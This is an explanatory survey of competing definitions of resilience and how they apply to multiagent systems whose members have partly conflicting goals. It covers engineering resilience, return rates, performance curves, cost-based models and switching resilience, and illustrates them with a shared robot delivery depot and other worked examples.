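# Resilience in multiagent systems: competing definitions and how they apply to agents with partly conflicting goals

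## What resilience means, and what changes when the system is a group of agents

Resilience is the capacity of a system to cope with disturbance. *From Metaphor to Measurement* (Carpenter, Walker and colleagues, 2001) traces the technical term to ecology and to a 1973 paper by C. S. Holling. Engineers, psychologists, economists and computer scientists have since adopted the term, mostly with their own definitions. *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (Proverbio, Katz and Giordano, 2025) puts the number of definitions as high as 70. *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues, 2024) offers one general definition for AI agents, the ability "to withstand, adapt to, and recover from disruptive events". *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics and benchmarks, repeats it.

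A multiagent system consists of several agents (programs, robots or people) that each choose their own actions in a shared environment. Often their goals overlap without being identical. Such agents form a mixed-motive group, in which an outcome can suit some members and harm others. Most definitions of resilience come from fields where the system has one goal, one controller or no goals at all, and they fit such groups badly.

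Suppose three firms each run one delivery robot from a shared depot. Orders come in at 30 parcels an hour, each order goes to the next robot with a charged battery, and each firm earns a fee per parcel. The robots take turns at two chargers, and each delivers 10 parcels an hour. Then one charger fails. Robot A, which parks beside the working charger, now delivers 16 parcels an hour. Robot B still delivers 10. Robot C, which parks at the far end of the depot, waits longest for power and delivers 4.

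Whether the system recovered depends on whose outcomes are measured. Customers see no change, because 30 parcels an hour still arrive. Firm A earns more than before the breakdown, but Firm C has lost 60% of its income.

The question is easy to answer for a single agent with a single task. *Defining AI Agents* includes a metric called "multi-step task resilience", which is the percentage of multi-step tasks in which an agent recovers by itself from early errors or ambiguities. This metric works because each task has one test of success. The depot has at least four tests, one for each firm and one for the customers, and the same outcome can pass some and fail others.

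### States, attractors and disturbances

The state space of a system is the set of all conditions it can be in. For the depot, a state is one combination of battery levels, robot positions and waiting parcels. A trajectory is the sequence of states the system passes through over time. *Resilience for Goal-Based Agents* (Leaf, Adams and colleagues, 2023) also includes the agent's action at each step, so a trajectory becomes a list of state-action pairs, (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁) and so on, up to a final state.

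An equilibrium is a state that the system does not leave unless something pushes it. A working depot has no equilibrium, because its batteries keep draining and filling, but it can settle into a repeating rota. "Attractor" is the broader term for whatever a system settles into. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (2025) applies the term to stable equilibria, stable oscillations and chaotic attractors (motion that stays within bounds and never quite repeats). Its example of an oscillation is the coexistence of predator and prey populations, in a system whose other attractors involve extinction.

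An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system ends up at that attractor. *Resilience of dynamical systems* (2021) gives an example in which the attractor is a circle of radius 1 in the plane and its basin is everything inside radius 3 except the exact centre. A system pushed to radius 2.9 drifts back to the circle, but one pushed to radius 3 or beyond does not. A system with several attractors can withstand large pushes at one and only small pushes at another, so *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* treats a resilience measure as a function of both the equations of motion and the particular attractor.

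A disturbance (many authors write "perturbation") is a change to the system's state, the rules by which the state changes, the agents or their goals. A suddenly flat battery changes the depot's state, while a broken charger changes the rules by which batteries charge. If firm B withdraws its robot, the set of agents changes, and if customers start paying firm B for punctuality instead of volume, its goal changes. The source of a disturbance also matters. An outside disturbance comes from the environment, as the charger failure does, while an inside disturbance comes from a member's own failure or change of behaviour.

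### Goals and joint plans

*Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) distinguishes achievement goals, which are to bring about a condition that typically does not hold yet, from maintenance goals, which are to keep a condition true. In the paper's temporal logic, an achievement goal for a condition φ is ◇φ ("φ holds eventually") and a maintenance goal is □φ ("φ always holds"). The paper also describes a reactive maintenance goal, □(¬φ → ◇φ), which means that whenever φ fails, it later holds again. This is close to the everyday idea of resilience as bouncing back, and it suggests why definitions based on recovery suit maintenance goals best.

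They suit achievement goals much less well, as an example from Leaf and colleagues shows. A driverless vehicle has delivered its goods and must cross mountains to reach its base. A boulder blocks the road at the entrance to a canyon, so the vehicle leaves the road, drops its empty containers to climb a steep slope, and gets stuck in sand. It lets air out of its tyres to regain grip, and must then steer differently on hard ground because the tyres are soft. The vehicle never returns to its earlier condition, but it doesn't have to, because success depends on whether it reaches its base.

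A joint plan, such as taking turns at the chargers, specifies what every agent in the group does. It is a Nash equilibrium if no agent gains by deviating from it alone. Turn-taking is a Nash equilibrium while both chargers work, because power is nearly always available and a robot gains nothing by staying plugged in past its turn. This sense of "equilibrium" is easy to confuse with the one in dynamics, where the word means a state that stays the same over time, whatever the agents want. A group can be in equilibrium in the dynamical sense while one of its members is about to abandon the plan.

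### Resilience, robustness and stability

Stability, in the sense Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced in 1892, means that trajectories that start close enough to an equilibrium stay close to it. "Close enough" may be a very small distance, so, as *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology* (2015) points out, this kind of stability does not measure how large a shock the system can survive. Robustness in control theory means that a property persists under uncertainty whose bounds the engineer has fixed beforehand. Proverbio and colleagues contrast this with resilience, which covers unforeseen events and recovery from them. *Beyond Robustness*, a survey of multi-robot systems by Prorok, Malencia and colleagues (2021), adds that a robust team withstands trouble without changing its structure, whereas a resilient team reorganises itself. Not everyone keeps the terms separate, and according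 to Proverbio and colleagues, epidemiologists often write "robustness" where others would write "resilience".

### Of what, to what, and by which standard

Carpenter and colleagues subtitled their paper "Resilience of What to What?" because they thought resilience could be measured only after specifying the system configuration and the disturbances of interest. One of their cases is the farm and lake country around the Great Lakes of North America. A lake there can be clear or turbid, and either condition can be resilient, so "the resilience of the lake" means very little unless the condition is specified. Phosphorus from fertiliser and manure pushes lakes towards the turbid condition. The period considered also matters. Iron axes probably helped early farming societies persist at first, because people could clear more forest and grow more food, but eventually so little forest remained that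 fallowing no longer restored the soil.

The lakes also show why "of what" and "to what" are not enough. Farmers gain from the phosphorus that fouls the water for anglers and towns. Carpenter and colleagues note that resilience can be undesirable, since polluted water supplies and dictatorships can both be highly resilient. Someone therefore has to choose the standard for judging the outcome. In *The power to define resilience in social–hydrological systems* (2019), Dewulf, Karpouzoglou and colleagues, who study water management, list five questions: resilience of what, at what scale, to what, for what purpose and for whom. They regard the answers as political choices, even when the people who make them present them as technical. For example, a levee may protect one neighbourhood but worsen the flood risk downstream (Stockholm Resilience Centre, *Governing and negotiating trade-offs is key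 to resilience*).

Whether a group of agents counts as resilient depends mostly on the standard. *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent RL* (2021), which studies agents that learn from rewards, specifies the system, the disturbance and the standard in one definition. The system is a group of agents, and the disturbance is any change that leaves the new environment within a distance K of the original one. The standard is that performance falls by no more than a constant factor, C_K. The user of the definition chooses how to measure performance, and at the depot that choice determines whether the group meets the standard. If performance is the total number of parcels delivered, the group has lost nothing. If it is the number that the worst-off robot delivers, performance has fallen to 40% of its earlier level.

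Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues reviewed definitions of resilience from many disciplines, asking who is resilient, to what, and what resilience consists of. They propose joint welfare as the standard for groups. This narrows the choice of measure, but someone still has to decide how to combine the members' results into one curve. They leave the formula to the context and mention the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all shares are equal, as one option. After the charger fails, the depot's total stays at 30 while its Gini index rises from 0 to about 0.27, so only the Gini index shows a disturbance, even though both numbers describe joint welfare.

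### Four families of definitions

Goodrich, Leaf and colleagues (2023), in *The Resilience Game*, sort earlier definitions into four families, all of which they find difficult to apply to multiagent groups:

- Engineering resilience is the ability to hold a desired property, such as stability or a level of performance, or to return to a desired equilibrium after a disturbance.
- Switching resilience is the ability to regain stability, perhaps around a new equilibrium, when operating conditions or goals change.
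- Viability is the ability to stay within a bounded region of the state space, with no assumption that a normal or resting condition exists.
- Ecological resilience is the ability of a system to retain its identity, and usually applies to natural systems, such as predators and prey, whose dynamics have no fixed stable point.

This division comes from one research group: Michael Goodrich, Jennifer Leaf, Julie Adams and Matthias Scheutz. They also wrote the longer paper, with Leaf as first author, which relates the same four categories to types of goal. In their view, engineering and ecological resilience presuppose maintenance goals. Viability can also handle achievement goals, as long as a threshold defines success. Switching resilience can serve both types of goal, but it lacks a precise mathematical form.

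Other surveys classify the definitions differently. Proverbio and colleagues find three main interpretations: the size of the disturbance that a system can take without moving to another attractor, the speed of its return to equilibrium, and its capacity to adapt or evolve. They call the first "ecological", so the word refers to a measurable size in their survey but to the persistence of an identity in the work of Goodrich and colleagues. Nisioti, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Resilience*, reviewed eleven disciplines and sorted systems into four types by whether their structure changes and whether their function changes. Two of the types are called "robustness", which Prorok and colleagues distinguish from resilience. Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience*, starts with rebound after trauma. Permacomputing's *The Four Concepts Of Resilience* lists the other three concepts as robustness,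 graceful extensibility (the ability to grow from surprises) and sustained adaptability over a system's life. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a distinction specific to agents, treating the recovery of accurate beliefs separately from the recovery of good actions, since an agent may know that the world has changed and still respond too late.

The fourfold scheme has the advantage that it was designed with mixed-motive groups in mind. However, it still classifies other people's definitions, and some of those would fit easily into two of its families.

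### How an outside disturbance sets off an inside one

The main contribution of Goodrich and colleagues is the observation that an outside disturbance can change agents' incentives when their goals do not align. The disturbance can benefit some agents and harm others, and a harmed agent may then have a reason to change its behaviour. That change is a second disturbance, from inside the group.

At the depot, turn-taking stops being a Nash equilibrium once the charger fails. Robot C can now deliver 7 parcels an hour instead of 4 by staying plugged in past its turn, while the other two wait with flat batteries.

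| Parcels per hour | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two chargers, taking turns | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| One charger, taking turns | 16 | 10 | 4 | 30 |
| One charger, C overstays | 11 | 8 | 7 | 26 |

The customers' first loss, four parcels an hour, comes from C's response and not directly from the broken charger. Robot B, which the breakdown itself had not affected, is now worse off and has its own reason to abandon the plan. Goodrich and colleagues call such a sequence a cascade. An engineer who tested the depot by switching off a charger while the robots kept to their old plan would record 30 parcels an hour and miss the cascade.

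In robotics, Prorok and colleagues had already warned of cascades, in which the failure of a single robot can undermine a whole team. Their robots mostly work together on a common mission, so the damage spreads because others depended on the robot that failed. Their survey treats agents with their own goals as a source of stress from outside the system. One example is human drivers, who share the road with a fleet of autonomous vehicles and are neither hostile nor cooperative. Whether C's overstaying counts as an outside or an inside disturbance depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. C is part of the environment if the system is only robots A and B, but if the system includes all three, the depot has to be resilient to the behavior of its own members.

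An agent with a reason to change its behavior may still not change it. If firm C regards four parcels an hour as good enough, its robot will keep taking turns and the cascade will not start. The depot's resilience therefore depends partly on how much its members want, which a description of its batteries, chargers and parcels would not include.

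## Engineering resilience: holding or returning to a desired state

Engineering resilience is a system's ability to hold or return to a desired state. The definition takes that state as given, so an engineer can measure resilience without asking what the system's members want. *Network Resilience* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a 2003 blackout that affected much of Italy. The blackout stopped 110 trains, stranding 30,000 passengers, and grounded all flights. Most places had power again several hours later. A power grid has one main purpose and a known normal level of service, so engineers can measure how far supply fell and how long it took to recover.

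This view has the advantage of producing numbers that people can check and compare. Once engineers have agreed on the desired state and the measure, anyone with the same data gets the same result. According to *Causal resilience curves* (2023), researchers use such measures to compare metro networks, types of incident and ways of intervening. The measures also cover how long a failure lasts, whereas a reliability of 0.9 gives only the chance of failure, 10%. But the comparisons depend on everyone using the same measure. Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach*, quote five definitions of engineering resilience and find no agreed way to measure the return to normal performance.

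The name comes from ecology. In 1984 the ecologist Stuart Pimm used "resilience" for how fast a system returns to equilibrium, an idea that *Resilience of dynamical systems* traces to John Maynard Smith and Robert May. In 1996 Holling named this "engineering resilience" to distinguish it from his own 1973 concept. Paglioni and colleagues explain that the name fits because engineers usually design a system around one best structure and then try to maintain that structure.

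### Return rate

Consider a reserve that can feed 100 deer. If x is the number of deer and t is the time in years, a standard model of the herd's growth is

dx/dt = 0.5x(1 − x/100).

The herd is in equilibrium at x = 100, where growth is zero. How fast it returns there depends on the slope of the right-hand side, 0.5 − 0.01x, which is −0.5 at the equilibrium. Because the slope is negative, small deviations shrink. A small deviation y follows dy/dt = −0.5y, so y(t) = y(0)e^(−0.5t). The return rate is therefore 0.5 per year, and the return time is 1/0.5 = 2 years, the time a deviation takes to fall to 1/e, or about 37%, of its initial size.

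If a hard winter leaves 90 deer, this rule predicts 96.3 deer two years later, and the full growth equation gives 96.1. If disease leaves only 10 deer, the rule predicts 67 and the full equation gives 23. The return rate is therefore accurate only for small disturbances. It also does not show how large a disturbance the system can recover from, which depends on the basin of attraction.

With several variables, the slope becomes a matrix that describes how each variable's rate of change responds to each of the others. The eigenvalues of this matrix are the rates at which particular combinations of deviations grow or shrink. The dominant eigenvalue, the one with the largest real part, belongs to the combination that shrinks most slowly. The return rate is minus the real part of this eigenvalue. Measuring the variables in different units doesn't change the return rate, which helps when comparing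 models.

However, the return rate can hide what one agent does to another. *Resilience of dynamical systems* compares several linear systems that all have a return time of 1 but behave differently at first. Two of them can be read as pairs of agents, where x₁ and x₂ are the agents' delays in hours:

dx₁/dt = −2x₁ and dx₂/dt = kx₁ − x₂, with k = 1 in one system and k = 5 in the other.

The number k measures how strongly the first agent's delay spills over to the second. The eigenvalues are −2 and −1 for any k, so both pairs have a return time of one hour. Suppose the first agent starts an hour late and the second starts on time. The second agent's delay peaks at 15 minutes if k = 1, but at 75 minutes if k = 5, which is longer than the delay that caused it.

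A measure called reactivity captures this difference. It is the highest initial growth rate of any small deviation, relative to its size. It is about −0.79 for k = 1, so every small deviation shrinks from the start, and about 1.05 for k = 5. Because reactivity treats the two delays as parts of one deviation, it would not show which agent is worse off.

### Resistance, recovery and the resilience triangle

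Many authors divide resilience into resistance and recovery. *Geographic and thematic gaps in wildfire resilience research* defines resistance as the ability to "withstand or absorb a disturbance without significant change" and recovery as the ability to return to the original or preferred state. Most of the papers it reviews address at least one, but only 20% address both. This matters because a measure of one poorly predicts the other. For example, a robot with a large battery may be barely affected by a power cut but take all night to recharge afterwards.

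Michel Bruneau and colleagues combined the two in 2003, in a study of resilience to earthquakes. Let Q(t) be the quality of a system's service at time t, as a percentage of the normal level. If the disturbance strikes at t₀ and service is back to normal at t₁, the loss of resilience is

∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt, taken from t₀ to t₁.

On a graph of service over time, this is the area between the normal level and the actual curve. If service drops at once and then recovers steadily, the area is a triangle. Suppose a power cut at the depot reduces deliveries from 30 to 18 parcels an hour, and they climb steadily back to 30 over five hours. The loss is ½ × 5 × 12 = 30 parcels, or one hour's normal work.

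If the rate drops to 24 parcels an hour and recovers over ten hours, the loss is also ½ × 10 × 6 = 30 parcels. A customer with an urgent parcel may well prefer one case to the other, although the total loss is the same. For this reason, *A General Multicriteria Optimization Perspective on Resilience* (2026) keeps three criteria separate: how soon the system returns to routine operation, how much performance it loses in total, and how deep the worst drop is. *Resilience as a Dynamical Property of Risk Trajectories in CPSoS* (2026), which studies large networks of computer-controlled machinery, similarly warns against reducing resilience to one number without considering the dynamics that produced it.

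The triangle is also too simple for many real events. In 2017 Panteli and colleagues replaced it with a trapezoid, according to *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023). The trapezoid allows for a gradual decline and a period when the system stays degraded. If the depot stayed at 18 parcels an hour for two hours before deliveries began to climb, the loss would rise from 30 parcels to 54.

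### Criticism and defence of the rebound curve

People often call such a graph a "resilience curve" or "rebound curve". *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) recommends "performance curve" instead, because the vertical axis usually shows performance rather than resilience. Daniel Eisenberg, Thomas Seager and David Alderson criticise the curve itself in "The rebound curve is a poor model of resilience" (2025). In his workshop slides *Resilience in Infrastructure Systems* (2025), Alderson argues that the curve confuses a process with its outcome. It does not show what people did during the crisis, how much effort it took, which actions helped or what they could have done better. Alderson thinks resilience is something a system does rather than something it has, and he considers the curve a potentially dangerous guide to decisions.

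The same three critics had already applied the curve to the near-collapse in 2017 of the Oroville dam, the tallest in the United States. In *What's wrong with the critical functionality curve for resilience?*, Eisenberg, Alderson and Seager (2019) drew several curves for the event. The measures of resilience changed with the period they considered and with the function they plotted, such as storing water or releasing it. The choice of function is a serious problem for a dam in danger, because opening the gates increases release and reduces storage. The critics also found that the curves did not represent the adaptive actions that saved the dam.

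The choice of measure can reverse a decision. *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (Eisenberg and Alderson, 2026) describes a power grid with a 10% chance of a moderate blackout, which loses 15 megawatt-hours, and a 1% chance of a severe one, which loses 1,000. The expected loss is 11.5 megawatt-hours. An upgrade that prevents the moderate blackout reduces the chance of failure from 11% to 1%, but the expected loss is still 10. An upgrade that prevents the severe blackout reduces the expected loss to 1.5, but leaves a 10% chance of failure. The better upgrade therefore depends on whether the engineer wants to reduce the chance of failure or the expected loss. The example is about vulnerability, but choosing between recovery time and accumulated loss as a measure involves the same kind of decision.

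The best defence of performance curves is that outcomes are evidence about processes. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) describes the curve as the observable result of a disruptive event and the system's response to it. An analyst can therefore use the curve to assess the quality of the response. A single curve covers only one event, but some researchers compare many curves, for example from different types of disruption. The 2019 complaint that people rarely plot curves for real crises is also weaker now. The 2023 study of power systems built curves from records of actual weather events and sorted the curves by shape, and the metro research uses data from real disruptions.

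This defence works for a power company that can study many similar outages, but it is weaker for a group of agents whose incentives have just changed. At the depot, the curve of total deliveries stays flat until robot C starts to overstay. Plotting one curve for each robot would show C's loss, but not how C will respond to it.

### A cost model for groups of agents

In *Systems Resilience*, presented at a 2013 conference on autonomous agents, Schwind, Okimoto and colleagues applied the idea of accumulated loss to systems that agents control. Their system consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a cost for every configuration (every way of assigning values to the variables). The system itself can change from one time step to the next, as agents make moves and outside events alter the results. For instance, an event may add a variable or raise the cost of a configuration.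 Over time, the system passes through a sequence of configurations, each with its cost.

Four properties describe such a sequence:

- Resistance means that the cost never exceeds a ceiling l, above which the damage is unacceptable.
- Recoverability means that whenever the cost rises above a safe level p, the extra cost that builds up before it returns is at most q.
- Functionality means that the average cost over a set period is at most f.
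- Stabilizability means that no single change of configuration costs more than s.

The paper's example is a country with three islands. The government spends a low, medium or high amount on each island, at a cost of 0, 1 or 3. It can afford at most 7 in total, and the safe level is 3. A disaster strikes the second and third islands, which then need high spending. The second recovers after one step and the third after two.

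| Time step | Island 1 | Island 2 | Island 3 | Total cost | Excess over 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Medium | High | High | 7 | 4 |
| 1 | Medium | Medium | High | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | Medium | Medium | Medium | 3 | 0 |

The excess is 4 + 2 = 6, so the sequence is recoverable with p = 3 and q = 6. If a new disaster hits the first island at step 2, the cost stays at 5 for one more step. The excess becomes 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, which is above q, so the sequence is no longer recoverable. The paper's formula adds up whole costs, which would give 7 + 5 = 12 in the first case. But the worked cases count only the excess, and the text describes q as extra cost, so Schwind and colleagues almost certainly meant the excess.

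The first sequence also has the other three properties. Its cost never exceeds 7. If the cost stays at 3 for three more steps, it averages 4 over the six steps. The most expensive change costs 4, the charge for keeping an island at high spending for two steps in a row.

A whole system counts as resilient only if one strategy guarantees all four properties, whatever outside events occur. This is stricter than testing each property separately, because the strategy that avoids expensive changes may not be the one that recovers at the lowest cost.

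An important limitation of the model for mixed-motive groups is that it uses one summed cost function for everyone. The total is 7 whichever two islands the disaster strikes. In another of the paper's examples, the country starts from high, medium and high spending and can return to medium everywhere by two routes. Counting spending alone, one route has an excess of 5 and the other an excess of 8. The cheaper route cuts the second island to low spending for two steps, while the other never does. The cheaper route therefore scores better on recoverability, although the charge for cutting spending counts against it under stabilizability.

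An analyst could apply the four tests to each agent's costs separately. Firm C would then fail a test of recoverability that the depot as a whole passes. But a strategy in this model prescribes one move for the whole system at each step, and the agents always carry it out. The model therefore doesn't account for an agent that would do better by making a different move.

### Recovering accurate beliefs and good actions

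*Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* comes closer to agents with their own goals. It sets separate requirements for their beliefs and their actions. Suppose that a fact φ₂ becomes true, such as "only one charger works". The requirement for beliefs is

(¬E φ₂) U[0, α₁] (G[0, β₁) E φ₂).

Here E φ₂ means that every agent knows φ₂, U means "until" and G means "throughout". The agents may be unaware of the change at first, but they must all know about it within α₁ time steps and continue to know about it for at least β₁ steps. The requirement for actions has the same form, with "every agent acts optimally" in place of "every agent knows φ₂". After their beliefs have recovered, the agents have α₂ steps to all start acting optimally, and they must continue to do so for at least β₂ steps.

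This definition requires agents to find whatever behaviour is best under the new conditions, whereas the earlier measures require them to return to their old behaviour. It also makes a trade-off explicit. Agents that revise their beliefs on little evidence recover quickly, but they are more likely to be wrong and have to revise them again.

Each agent's actions count as optimal by its own standard, and the paper explicitly assumes no joint optimum or equilibrium. But it also treats other agents' behaviour as part of each agent's environment. If agents affect each other's payoffs, a state in which they all act optimally at once is therefore effectively a Nash equilibrium. If every robot at the depot overuses the charger and none would gain by giving way alone, the group counts as recovered, however few parcels it delivers. Some groups also have no such state. If robot A does best by charging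 when robot C does not, and robot C does best by charging when A does, then under any fixed pair of schedules one of them could do better by changing.

The definition also assumes a minimum time between disturbances, because the agents need time to recover and show that the recovery lasts. The gap must exceed both α₁ + β₁ and α₁ + α₂ + β₂. If the robots have 10 minutes to learn of a change and 20 to adjust, and must then act well for 60, disturbances must be more than 90 minutes apart. Partly conflicting goals make this hard to guarantee, since one disturbance can set off another almost immediately, as the broken charger does at the depot.

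The paper's simulations do not test such conflicts. Twelve agents repeatedly choose among 16 actions with uncertain rewards, and the rewards suddenly change after 1,400 of 2,500 steps. Agents that announced the changes they detected and also pooled their data on rewards recovered fastest. This is good evidence that communication speeds up recovery when agents want the same thing. But all 12 agents faced the same rewards and did not compete for them, so whatever was best for one was also best for the group. Firm C competes with the others for chargers, so it might have good reason not to tell them that one had become free.

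### Baselines, learning and achievement goals

All the measures of return need a baseline, and members of a group may disagree about what it should be. If the depot's charger takes five hours to repair and the robots keep taking turns, firm C loses 30 parcels relative to the old levels, firm A gains 30 and the group loses nothing. Firm A may even prefer to use the new state as the baseline, which would make the repair the harmful disturbance.

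One response is to let the people affected decide how much each service matters. *A new end-user-oriented and dynamic approach to post-disaster resilience quantification* does this in a hypothetical case with a shelter, a school and a water supply. The weight stakeholders give the shelter falls to zero over the 30 days after a disaster, while the weight they give the school rises from zero. They give the water supply no weight for the first 14 days because a backup system lasts about that long. This is sensible if everyone can use the backup. A household without access to it would want the water supply to count from the first day, and the method still needs someone to settle that disagreement.

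When agents learn, the baseline changes over time. Suppose the robots have been finding better routes and, without a month-long disruption, would have improved from 30 parcels an hour to 34. Returning to 30 is a full recovery by the old standard, but it is 4 parcels an hour short of what they would have achieved. *A General Multicriteria Optimization Perspective on Resilience* avoids a fixed baseline by measuring the gap from the system's nominal course, the one it would have followed undisturbed. For learning agents, that course is an estimate, because what each robot learns depends on what the others do.

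The return rate has a related problem, because learning changes the equations used to calculate it. *Resilience of dynamical systems* notes that eigenvalues are generally not useful when the matrix changes over time. The paper uses a more general bound on how fast deviations shrink, but this still requires a reference trajectory for the system to approach.

Learning agents can also create disturbances. In the simulations of beliefs and actions, agents that pooled their data sometimes detected a change that had not happened. Because the data was shared, many of them started searching for the change at the same time, and the group's reward fell by 10–25% for 40 to 50 steps. The effect on total reward was negligible, but a performance curve would show a drop and a recovery with no outside cause.

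Achievement goals fit this view worst, because an agent with such a goal may have no earlier state worth returning to. Suppose the depot must deliver 200 parcels in an eight-hour day and has delivered 120 after four hours, when something goes wrong. If deliveries fall to 20 an hour and never recover, the depot still reaches 200. If they stop for three hours and then return to their earlier rate of 30 an hour, it ends the day with 150. By the standard of engineering resilience, the depot recovers only in the second case, where it misses its goal.

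## Switching resilience: regaining stability when conditions or goals change

A system has switching resilience if it can regain stability in a new state or with a new goal. A depot that stops for three hours and then returns to its old rate has recovered, but it still misses its target for the day. It might do better to change the target, for instance by delivering medicines that afternoon and leaving books until morning.

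Apollo 13 is a well-known example of switching resilience. In 1970 three astronauts were on their way to the Moon when an explosion crippled their spacecraft. They no longer had enough oxygen to get home by the original flight plan, but they and NASA's staff on the ground found another way. *Problem Solving/Decision Making and Procedures for Unexpected Events* (Pruchnicki, Key and Rao, 2019) calls the mission a "successful disaster". The crew did not land on the Moon, which was the original goal, but they achieved the new goal of returning home safely.

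### The competence envelope

The idea comes from Robert Hoffman and Peter Hancock's 2017 article "Measuring Resilience" in *Human Factors*. They write about work systems, which are people and machines that do a job together, such as the pilots, aircraft and ground staff on a flight. A work system's competence envelope is the range of conditions in which it can achieve its goals.

*Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022) quotes Hoffman and Hancock's definitions of adaptivity and resilience. Adaptivity is the capacity to achieve the same goals when events push the system towards the edge of its envelope. The system may move staff or money around, or even find new ways to succeed. Resilience is the capacity to change when events push the system past that edge. The system may then have to revise some or all of its goals,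 procedures, resources, roles and responsibilities, which gives it a new envelope and in effect makes it "a different system".

Suppose the depot's goal is to deliver every parcel on the day it is ordered. If robot B's battery goes flat and the other two robots take its parcels for an hour, the depot is adapting. But if the only working charger weakens, and the three robots can deliver only 18 of the 30 parcels ordered each hour, no schedule can meet the goal. The depot is then resilient in Hoffman and Hancock's sense if it settles into a new way of working, such as accepting only urgent parcels. By this standard, much of what engineers call resilience, such as restoring power after a blackout, is adaptivity.

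The name "switching resilience" appears in the 2023 papers by Goodrich and colleagues and Leaf and colleagues, where it distinguishes this idea from the other three families. Hoffman and Hancock probably did not coin the name, since the term in the definitions that Hancock and colleagues quote is just "resilience".

### Timing the switch

According to Pruchnicki and colleagues, Hoffman and Hancock propose to measure resilience by how long a work system takes to do each of three things: recognise and characterise an anomaly, specify new goals, and identify and muster new resources. Because all three are measured in units of time, the results can be compared across kinds of work, such as aviation and hospital care.

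Timing each stage separately also reveals differences that a performance curve can hide. Suppose two depots each need an hour to start working in a new way after a charger fails, and their performance curves look identical. At the first depot, detecting the fault takes 50 minutes and everything else takes 10, so it needs better sensors. At the second, the agents detect the fault at once but spend 50 minutes arguing about which parcels to drop.

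Hoffman and Hancock recommend putting the work system through staged scenarios to get such data without waiting for a disaster. The results will depend on how surprising the scenarios are. Pruchnicki and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which Casner and colleagues presented pilots with abnormal events, some as practiced in training and some in unfamiliar circumstances. The pilots responded well and consistently to the practiced events but much worse and less consistently to the others. A team that switches quickly in a drill may therefore be slow to switch in a real emergency.

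Speed is also no measure of whether the new goal is a good one. Prorok and colleagues list measuring system-wide changes, such as reconfiguration, as an open problem for robot teams. They suggest also considering how well the team performs at its new equilibrium and how many equilibria would keep it working.

### Graceful extensibility

David Woods, who studies safety in complex systems, uses the term "graceful extensibility" for a system's ability to stretch its capacity when surprises push it to the edge of what it can handle. Its opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse at that edge. In *Dr. David D. Woods*, an interview with the software magazine *Increment*, he too describes an envelope within which a system succeeds. He adds that its boundaries move because resources are finite and the world keeps changing.

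Both accounts concern the limits of a system's competence, and neither judges a system by whether it returns to its old state. Hoffman and Hancock look for a new stable state, while Woods wants the system to be able to keep extending its capacity, since more surprises will follow. If the depot rents a mobile charger in every shortage and returns it afterwards, it shows graceful extensibility in Woods's terms. Hoffman and Hancock would probably call this adaptivity, because the goal stays the same.

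Woods (2018) also argues that the ability to stretch or change a plan must exist before anyone needs it. Some evidence from pilots supports this. In a 2018 experiment by Landman and colleagues, which Pruchnicki and colleagues also describe, pilots who had practised manoeuvres in unpredictable and varied ways did better in a later surprise scenario than those who had practised the same manoeuvres predictably. Staley and Scheutz take a comparable approach with robots in *Evaluating Task-General Resilience Mechanisms in a Multi-Robot Team Task*. They built general mechanisms for detecting and mitigating disturbances into the robots' control architecture, instead of designing a response for each task.

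IEEE CSS's *Conference Plenary Lecture* extends Woods's claim to all adaptive systems, including biological ones, and argues that all of them need graceful extensibility to survive in the long run. This is hard to test, because one can always say that a collapsed system lacked that capacity.

### A robot collective that loses half its members

Leaf and colleagues simulated collectives of 50 to 500 robots that had to choose the best of several sites. Robots explored from a central hub and recruited others to the sites they found, so a robot's role changed as the decision developed. The researchers removed 25% or 50% of the robots when 15%, 35% or 60% of the collective had reached agreement.

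The study compared two algorithms for choosing a site. Under the basic one, robots that found a poor site nearby tended to start recruiting others immediately, and the collective often chose it over a better site further away. Under the modified one, such robots waited at the hub until others had returned. In one set of conditions with 200 robots, the modified algorithm reached the required chance of a correct choice 2,161 time steps sooner. The difference grew to 2,378 steps when a quarter of the robots disappeared and 2,536 when half did.

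Leaf and colleagues judged both algorithms resilient to the loss of robots, although the basic one still made poor choices in difficult conditions. In *Measuring Resilience in Collective Robotic Algorithms*, Leaf and Adams (2022) likewise found that two such algorithms coped well with changes in the number of robots, but that this did not come with high overall performance.

The remaining robots could keep exploring and recruiting without dispute because they all wanted the best site. This is good evidence that a group with a common goal can keep working after losing half its members, but not that a group can agree on a new goal, since the goal never changed.

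### Changing the goal, and the missing mathematics

Switching resilience is attractive mainly because it is the only one of the four classical notions that expressly allows the goal to change. Some disturbances make a goal impossible or pointless, and an agent that keeps pursuing it is being stubborn rather than resilient. Abandoning the Moon landing saved the Apollo 13 crew, but a definition that measured recovery by progress towards the landing would have counted that decision as a failure.

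*Struggling With Change*, a study of collectives, gives a further reason to avoid a fixed standard. It argues that collectives have no resilient reference state, because individuals join and leave and their relations change quickly, so it measures robustness and adaptivity instead. In data from a group of software developers, it finds that resilience rises for a time and then declines. The study supports Hoffman and Hancock's refusal to insist on the old state, but it also raises a problem for them, since it may be hard to say when a group has regained stability if it never settles for long.

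Switching resilience lacks the precise mathematical form that Leaf and colleagues want, so it does not specify which new states are acceptable or how soon the system must reach one. To make the idea precise, they offer their own formalism, in which an agent is resilient to a disturbance if it is still likely enough to achieve its goal in time. The required probability represents the size of the competence envelope.

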